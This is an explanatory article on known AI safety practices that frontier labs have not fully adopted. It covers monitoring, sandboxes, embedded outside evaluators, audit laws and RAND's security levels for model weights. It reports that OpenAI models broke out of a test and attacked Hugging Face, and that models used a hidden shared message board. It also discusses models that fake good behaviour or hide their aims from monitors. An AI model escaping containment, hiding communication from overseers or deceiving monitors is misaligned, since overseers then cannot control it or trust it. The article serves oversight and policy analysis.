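# The implementation backlog: known safety practices that frontier AI labs have not yet adopted

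## What the claim says and where it comes from

The implementation backlog is the set of known safety practices that a frontier lab has not adopted, or has adopted for only part of its work. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. A practice counts as known if someone has described it publicly, most specialists think it is worthwhile, and a lab could apply it without a new scientific result. Examples include security controls on a lab's own computers; sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep a model under test or in training away from real systems; monitoring of what models do; red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail; and staged release, in which a few trusted users get a model before everyone else does.

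The claim is that the implementation backlog holds back AI safety at the leading labs more than any missing discovery does. On this view, researchers and engineers have already written down much of what would make the labs safer, but the labs either have not yet done it or have done it only for the products they sell, not for the models they use themselves.

Ordinary software flaws are an example. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Finding and patching such flaws is one of the oldest jobs in computing and requires no theory of how AI models think. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the scale was representative of what AI-driven vulnerability searches were finding across the industry. The count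 does not show how serious the issues were, and AI tools that can find this many flaws are recent, so Anthropic probably could not have found them all easily a few years earlier. Even so, a company that recruits staff on its reputation for caution had these flaws in its systems.

In economic terms, the claim is that the binding constraint on AI safety is applying known practices rather than discovering new ones. A binding constraint is the shortage that limits the result, so relieving any other shortage changes little. A bakery with one small oven, for example, sells no more bread after it hires a second baker. If application is the constraint, a new result on how to train honest models only adds to the results that labs have yet to use, while a month of a security engineer's time lowers the risk straight away. If discovery is the constraint, a lab could carry out every published practice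 perfectly and still build a system that it cannot control. The constraint may also differ between dangers, so the claim could easily be right about theft of model weights and wrong about misalignment. Theft of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) looks mostly like a shortage of security work. Misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, looks more like a shortage of science once the model is far more capable than the people checking it.

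### Five stages of adoption

Whether a lab "has" a practice is rarely a yes-or-no matter. Five stages separate an idea from a safeguard that anyone outside can rely on:

1. Someone has described the practice in public.
2. The lab has promised to follow it.
3. The lab applies it to public products.
4. The lab applies it to internal use and training.
5. Outsiders have confirmed that the lab does so.

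A lab can be at different stages of adopting a practice in different parts of its work. For example, the leading labs already apply the practice of assessing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before anyone uses it to their public products. Even a persistent critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs test their models before release and that third-party testing has become normal, though he doubts that the tests have much power to stop anything.

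Internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of its own models for its own work, is further behind. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November 2026 Amodei was still proposing a law that would make labs assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, not just when they launch it. Some labs may already do this without a law, and Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following his framework, but he presents those steps as experiments, without a permanent commitment. For internal work, then, the practice is somewhere between publicly described and partly adopted.

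The difference matters in practice because a model can do harm before it becomes a product. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI said it never meant to release, so a safeguard that starts at release would not have covered it.

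Labs can also promise outside confirmation without fully delivering it. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. According to thezvi, the labs have let evaluators in but withheld some of the access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Three kinds of measure

Safety measures also differ in how ready they are to use. Some can be applied now, and a lab needs only to decide to do so and assign people. Others are known in principle but need heavy engineering, and nobody has invented the rest yet.

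Alarms that stop a machine when nobody responds are old technology. On 2 September, less than two months after the July attack, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and that trigger an automatic pause if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that window. Anthropic said it had built something similar. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months trained models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, which its staff discovered only in the wake of the attack. That OpenAI added the alarm so quickly is fairly good evidence that it did not need a new discovery to do so. It is weaker evidence that the alarm would have caught the message board, since the alarm responds only to activity that the detector recognises as worrying.

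Other practices require heavy engineering. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. Security specialists have long understood the reasons for both measures. The difficulty is rebuilding the systems researchers work in while they are still using them. Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first, large phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. According to Mathur, it was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. That time and staff would otherwise have gone into making models more capable.

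Nobody has invented a dependable way to ensure that a system much more capable than people pursues the aims its developers intended, and to know that it does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, denies that the field is just a year or two from working this out with high confidence, even with AI systems speeding up the research. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, wants slower development partly to get far better interpretability (methods for seeing what goes on inside a model) and a much better science of how AI behaviour develops. Money and diligence can speed up this research but cannot guarantee when it will succeed.

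A single practice may involve all three kinds of work. In monitoring, tools that raise an alarm are ready to use. It would take an engineering project to extend monitoring coverage (the share of a lab's model activity that is monitored) to everything the lab's models do in training and internal use. Reliably telling whether a capable model is hiding its aims from the monitor is an open scientific problem. So a lab can truthfully report that it "has monitoring" without saying which of these it has solved.

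The dispute over the claim is about how much of the risk falls into each kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. If nine-tenths of that comes from failures that ready measures and heavy engineering would prevent, a lab that applied everything would reduce the chance to 1 percent. If only three-tenths does, the chance would still be 7 percent. Nobody can measure the real division in advance, and it shifts as models improve. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, in a comment that thezvi reprints, blames the recent incidents on monitoring and sandboxing that were inadequate "relative to model capability". A sandbox good enough for last year's models may be inadequate for this year's, so a lab that doesn't keep improving its known practices falls behind.

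### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that known practices, executed well, make the risk very small. In the example above, this means that almost no risk would remain once the ready measures and heavy engineering were in place.

The weak form of the claim is that the next engineer or month of work lowers risk more when spent on the backlog of known practices than on anything else. This can be true even if no known practice can reduce 7 of the 10 percentage points of risk. A month spent on alarms might take half a point off the total, while a month of alignment research takes off a tenth of a point on average, because most research months lead nowhere. Once a lab has adopted the easy and obvious practices, the weak form may well stop being true, because the next month could do more good in research. The weak form also assumes that effort can move freely, which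 is only partly true, since a good interpretability researcher is not automatically a good security engineer.

People often run the two forms together, and two statements from 2026 invite it.

Amodei made the better known one. At the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says risks never reach zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". For example, he says that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and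 whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

This comes close to the strong form, but Amodei does not say that the right choices consist of practices already known. Testing safeguards and holding a model back are known practices, but how well anyone can look inside a model depends on ongoing research. He also does not say that the labs, including his own, are now making all the right choices, or that they could make the risks very small at the present speed. He wants development to slow down, though he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if the labs used it to advance alignment, which only makes sense if part of what they need is still to be learned.

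Amodei also gives little argument for the words "very small". thezvi calls the position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to hold it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to show others how to do so responsibly. Having that motive would not make Amodei wrong. Amodei does describe how good practices spread. He says recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. If he is right, that is a reason to expect the backlog to shrink, but it is not evidence about how much risk would remain once the backlog was gone.

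The other statement is from Dean Ball, who believes, as thezvi reports it, that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Ball co-authored the White House AI Action Plan. He was to start as OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures on 6 July 2026, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), so in August he was speaking as a lab employee.

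Ball's claim is conditional on moderate prudence, and he does not assert that the labs are showing it. He does not equate moderate prudence with security controls, monitoring or any other list of practices, and his "probably" is much weaker than "very small" risk. He says that moderate prudence across a whole modern civilisation adds up to more brainpower than all of humanity could muster until very recently. "Moderate" thus describes how hard each participant has to try, though the total effort is enormous. Moderate prudence may also include slowing down. Ball signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, and he says that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz thinks Ball is optimistic because, although he takes very capable AI seriously, he does not expect the kind of superintelligence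 that Mowshowitz expects.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reaches a similar conclusion from quite different premises. It argues that AI is a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that keeping control of it requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. Amodei cannot rely on this argument, because he writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another. Safety measures that nobody has invented yet hardly matter if AI remains a tool, but they might matter more than the known ones if it does not. In that case, an optimist has to explain why known practices would still be enough.

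### From 2023 to the slowdown calls of 2026

In 2023, before these statements, Holden Karnofsky drew the same distinction between work that is slow and work that nobody can schedule. He was then helping to get labs to adopt responsible scaling policies, which are promises to make the building of more capable models depend on the safeguards in place. (He disclosed at the time that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He wrote that sufficient protection would need huge advances in several areas, including information security, which could take years to build up, and alignment science, where the necessary breakthroughs had no timeline and even decades might or might not be enough.

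Karnofsky's point was close to the opposite of the strong form. He thought that if transformative AI arrived within a few years, neither the security nor the science would be ready, and in a world where everyone shared his views he would have wanted a global pause. He was more hopeful in *Success without dignity*, which called danger likely by default but not assured, and allowed that relatively moderate investments in the accuracy of the feedback that trains a model could imaginably go a long way. Later statements of the optimistic view have tended to be less cautious.

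In the summer of 2026, what to do with more time became a practical question. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They wanted the option to gain time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down, according to the text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an outright pause. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported him, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). Amodei's essay of 30 November added proposals for legislation. Representative Greg Casar replied the same night that he and Sanders already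 had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

These people want quite different amounts of time, partly because they divide the risk differently. The July signers named security measures and oversight, which are largely work that a lab could start now and finish by a date it could estimate. Lifland puts much more weight on work that nobody yet knows how to do, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

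## How anyone can tell which practices are in place

Whether extra time should go mainly to engineering or to research depends partly on how much engineering is left. Measuring the implementation backlog requires a list of recommended practices, evidence about what each lab does, and a judgement about when that evidence is good enough to count a practice as adopted.

The size of a lab's backlog can depend heavily on what counts as adopting a practice. Suppose a list has ten practices, and a lab has promised all ten, applies eight to its public products and four to its internal work, and has let outsiders confirm one. Its backlog is zero if a promise is enough, two if the practice must apply to public products, six if it must apply to internal work, and nine if outsiders must have confirmed it. A spokesman for the lab could therefore report a backlog of zero and a critic a backlog of nine,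 and both could be factually correct.

### What belongs on the list

In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 92 experts at AI labs, universities and civil-society organisations for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and 51 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what labs trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. On average, they agreed with every statement. About 98 percent agreed at least somewhat that labs should assess risks before deployment, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, have third parties audit their models, restrict how people use them, and carry out red-teaming.

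That survey makes it hard for a lab to claim in 2026 that nobody had suggested outside audits. It is less useful for counting a backlog because its statements are so general. For example, "red-teaming" could mean two contractors typing hostile prompts for an afternoon or a team attacking a model for three months. The researchers also chose whom to ask, and more than 40 percent of those people did not answer, so the near-unanimous result may slightly overstate agreement.

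The industry has its own list of mitigations, in a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The report sorts them into five families. One limits what a model knows, for example by filtering its training data. Another trains the model to behave well, and a third automatically detects dangerous use and intervenes. A fourth controls who can use a model and what the model can reach, through measures such as staged release and sandboxes. The last helps outsiders defend against AI-enabled threats.

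The report covers measures that the Forum's members have "employed or researched", so a listed measure may not be in use at any lab. Some entries are also far from ready. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, may be easy to reverse with a little more training on a small set of examples. The Forum also acknowledges that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo safety training. Counting every unused entry as part of a lab's backlog would therefore include too much. It would also miss some problems, because the report leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. For example, the list would not cover the 18,000 security issues that Anthropic found in its own systems.

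*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) comes closest to separating the backlog from other problems. It sorts the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, into three categories: scientists or engineers disagree on the answer, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or everyone appears to agree on what to do but organisations still fall short. The third category is the implementation backlog under another name, so a large group of specialists treats the backlog as real and distinct from gaps in the science.

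Conflicts with established risk management make it harder to count which practices are in place. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and Ziosi and colleagues think that some emerging frontier safety practices may undermine older methods of managing risk. A lab can therefore carry out a practice faithfully and still fall short of what a safety engineer in aviation or nuclear power would expect. Recording the practice as adopted would be correct, but it could lead readers to think the lab meets those expectations.

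The number of entries in a category also doesn't measure the size of the backlog. Ziosi and colleagues call their list illustrative and warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand poorly. They also leave out risk communication, review and record-keeping to keep the project manageable, though one would expect plain failures of execution in those areas.

### What labs put in writing

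Published policies are the easiest evidence to collect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on nine elements, including capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection), security for model weights, and conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success.

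All twelve policies include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven include weight security. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include a promise of full elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that brings out everything it can do. According to METR's entries for each company, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 have all nine elements. xAI's policy has six and lacks conditions for halting development, a promise of full elicitation, and a timetable for evaluations.

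By this measure, OpenAI had no backlog in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face attack. The attack doesn't show that METR miscounted, because METR was comparing documents, and none of its nine elements covers isolating tests from real systems. But the comparison would have been almost no help in predicting which lab would have trouble with its sandboxes.

Some commitments are also firmer than others. xAI's policy outlines procedures that the company "may utilize". Magic, a smaller developer, gives illustrative levels of dangerous ability and promises to develop the detailed tests later. METR counts both as having capability thresholds. Policies also change, and the comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

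A lab can run the safety tests it promised but rush them to meet a deadline. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests models for severe risks. According to the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Many of those employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new framework as an afterthought. Because OpenAI did run the tests, comparing policies or even checking which evaluations were completed would have revealed no failure.

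Report cards cover more than policy comparisons do. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute gathers evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and a panel of outside experts uses this evidence to grade each company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. The top three companies were furthest ahead of the rest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

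A company can also improve its grade in those domains by publishing more. A company that tests its models carefully and tells nobody will look much like one that barely tests them. The low grades for existential safety are harder to explain by a lack of publication, because a company with a convincing plan for controlling very capable systems would have every reason to publish it. But if nobody has invented such a plan, the D reflects a gap in the science, which doesn't belong in a backlog of known practices.

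Transparency scores are designed to reward disclosure, regardless of whether the disclosed practice is good. The December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave OpenAI a point for disclosing the name of the program that collects web pages for training and how website owners can block it. That is fair for a transparency index, but it would be a mistake to quote the total as a safety score.

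Whistleblowing protections are hard to judge from documents. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Later that year, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the firings were justified, and they may have had nothing to do with whistleblowing. Still, OpenAI employees deciding whether to talk to an outsider probably think more about those firings than about the text of the policy.

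Public evidence can also make a backlog look larger than it is, because labs have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports Anthropic's view that some of what it knows would help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are trade secrets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a blank in a comparison of labs means that a lab lacks a practice or that it has one and won't describe it.

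### What an evaluator inside the lab can see

Outside reviewers have supplied some of this missing information. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, the company's own safety claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research. For this review, METR used a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had blacked out for the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore judge whether the blacked-out passages made an important difference. But it was still checking a document that Anthropic had written, and it could only ask about things it knew to ask about.

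An embedded evaluator can find things that nobody thought to report. With an employee's access, she could read the records of a training run, see which alerts the monitors raised and how staff responded, and ask the engineer on duty why one alert went unanswered for a day. She could discover that a rule in the published policy applies to one team's computers but not to another's. A lab that applies a practice to its products but not to all of its internal work has gaps like this, and it might not know about all of them.

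Amodei and Altman both promised "employee-like" access in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and system access, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools.

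The arrangements differ a good deal, as the terms of three of them show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
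| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed access, unless OpenAI approves a request |
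| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to the promise. The company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic. It set four requirements for evaluators: expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour in a test; independence, which means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish. The METR team does not share its work with other METR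 researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Experts told Reuters that they worry about independence for this reason. Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

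METR is also the exception among Anthropic's partners. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

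Model architecture is probably the most important information withheld from METR. An evaluator can check whether a monitor was running without it, but might need it to judge whether the monitor could work, for example if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read. Anthropic is worried about leaks because the same evaluators may work for its competitors. It says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

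Assessors' access at OpenAI falls further short of what was promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she adds that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

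Assessors also have trouble publishing what they learn in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off during part of a training run. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right has some value because repeated refusals would look bad, but readers still would not learn that the monitor was off. Establishing the fact independently is also harder for a team that cannot read staff messages about it.

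Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a reason to be angry with his former employer, but the published terms support his main point.

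OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. A six-week or four-month pilot is a reasonable way to begin something this new, and it is far more than outsiders had before. The researchers who looked into the July attack spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

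Transluce's terms also include some useful protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, but the public version will contain no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. So Transluce could find a problem in a prototype like the one involved in the July attack and be unable to tell anyone outside OpenAI.

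What evaluators examine matters at least as much as the access they get. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find faults in training runs, which looks to him a lot like contract work. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success), including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.

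The pilots could still give a fair idea of how well one part of the backlog, OpenAI's monitoring, works in the areas they cover. Apollo will examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion, and METR's search may find behaviour that the monitors missed. The pilots are not designed to establish whether OpenAI protects its model weights properly or has repaired its sandboxes.

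### Audit laws and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI granted all this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. So far, the law deals more with what labs publish than with the access they give. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the passage that METR quotes. The written policies now carry more weight than when they were purely voluntary, because a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but someone still has to detect the violation.

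Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concerned outside reviewers. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify a developer's safety work, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither would have required frontier labs to be audited. Amodei wants federal legislation to go further. His November outline treats embedded evaluators as a separate principle from testing and auditing, which suggests that he doesn't think one can replace the other. An evaluator who stays at the lab can notice problems that an audit might miss if it checks a fixed list of requirements at a set time.

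Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers similar matters but is not legally binding. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

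OpenAI presents its assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, and thezvi suspects that the company is retreating to the accord's weaker promise. OpenAI may well be keeping its commitments under the accord, but it clearly hasn't yet done what Altman pledged.

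### How large the backlog is

No one can reliably estimate the size of the whole backlog, but its size at some stages is fairly clear. The leading labs have little left to add to their written commitments. By the end of 2025, the commitments of four of the five best-known frontier labs included every element that METR looked for, and xAI's included two-thirds of them.

The labs have done least to let outsiders confirm which practices are in place. For most practices at most labs, the public still has to rely on the lab's own statements. METR has had employee-like access to Anthropic only since October 2026, and OpenAI's assessors cover narrow subjects under short contracts.

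Missing practices inside the labs are much harder to count. Incidents set a minimum, since each one that a known practice would have stopped reveals at least one gap. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. If he is right, the minimum is higher than the publicly known cases suggest. It may not be 80 times higher, because one badly isolated test system can cause many incidents, and some of the 80 might be failures that no known practice would have prevented. A lab with few reported incidents may have good controls, or it may not have looked very hard for incidents.

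The percentage of listed practices that a lab has adopted is not a useful measure, because the practices differ enormously in how much risk they remove. Strength in one also often does nothing for weakness in another, as when a lab has excellent red-teaming but a sandbox that leaks.

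## Protecting model weights and internal systems from theft

Security against theft is easier to grade than most safety practices because a public scale exists for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop. A lab at level 3, for example, should be able to keep out a criminal gang but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service.

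### Why a stolen model escapes other safeguards

Most of a lab's other safeguards work only while the model runs on computers the lab controls. There, the lab can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close an account, or withdraw a model that turns out to be worse than expected. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model unmonitored on other hardware and retrain it, sometimes very cheaply, to stop refusing requests.

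A company also can't take back stolen weights, though it can shut out people who are using its model without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company.

Stealing a model's weights lets a thief use the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. Those figures are from 2024, but training a model still costs vastly more than running it. Theft could also end a country's lead in AI. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months in general, as Mathur reports, and a Chinese lab that obtained the weights of the best American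 model could close that gap in a day.

Labs also have secrets that are much smaller than weights, such as a better training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such secrets and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them. An employee can give away some of these secrets in a short conversation, and a visitor might learn one from a glance at a screen. Weights are easier to protect because they form one enormous file that few people need to read directly. Protecting weights from theft serves no purpose if the developer publishes them.

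### The five levels

To develop the original scale, RAND interviewed about 30 specialists, including security staff at frontier labs and national security officials. It collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers. Eight looked infeasible for anyone less capable than a leading state-backed group, so a lab that plans only for criminals might overlook them.

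Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
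| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access for few people, approval by more than one person, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use, four independent layers |
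| 5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a network with no outside connection except for production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary computer security, and the main difficulty is applying it everywhere. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. Similarly, a lab that guards its main copy of the weights perfectly can still lose them through a second copy that somebody made for an experiment and forgot.

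Level 3 is the first to deal with insiders. The most important controls are reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and requiring two of them to approve anything sensitive. Suppose each person with access has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of agreeing to steal the weights for a bribe. The chance that at least one agrees is about 63 percent with 1,000 people and 2 percent with 20. If copying the weights also requires two people's approval, the briber needs two of the 20, and the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because an intelligence service that had recruited one employee would look for a second. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

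At level 4, a lab can no longer rely on software alone to protect its weights. Ordinarily, a server holds weights in readable form while the model runs, so an attacker who takes over the server can copy them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip that does the calculations, so an attacker who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. The chip receives the weights only after it proves, with a key the manufacturer built into it, that it is genuine and running approved software. It then decrypts the weights, and encrypts them again before anything leaves the chip.

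RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production. It still had gaps two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of the isolation that confidential computing provides. Commercial designs also assumed that nobody would physically attack the chip.

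### A limit on outgoing data

The size of the weights also helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up about 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. A thief could copy it out in under three hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, the same theft takes 11.6 days, which gives defenders time to notice.

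The thief would also have to use the whole connection for those 11.6 days, leaving no room for the lab's own work. To stay hidden, he might use only 1 percent of the connection, but then the theft would take more than three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. He could shorten this by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte, for example, would halve the time and probably make the model slightly worse.

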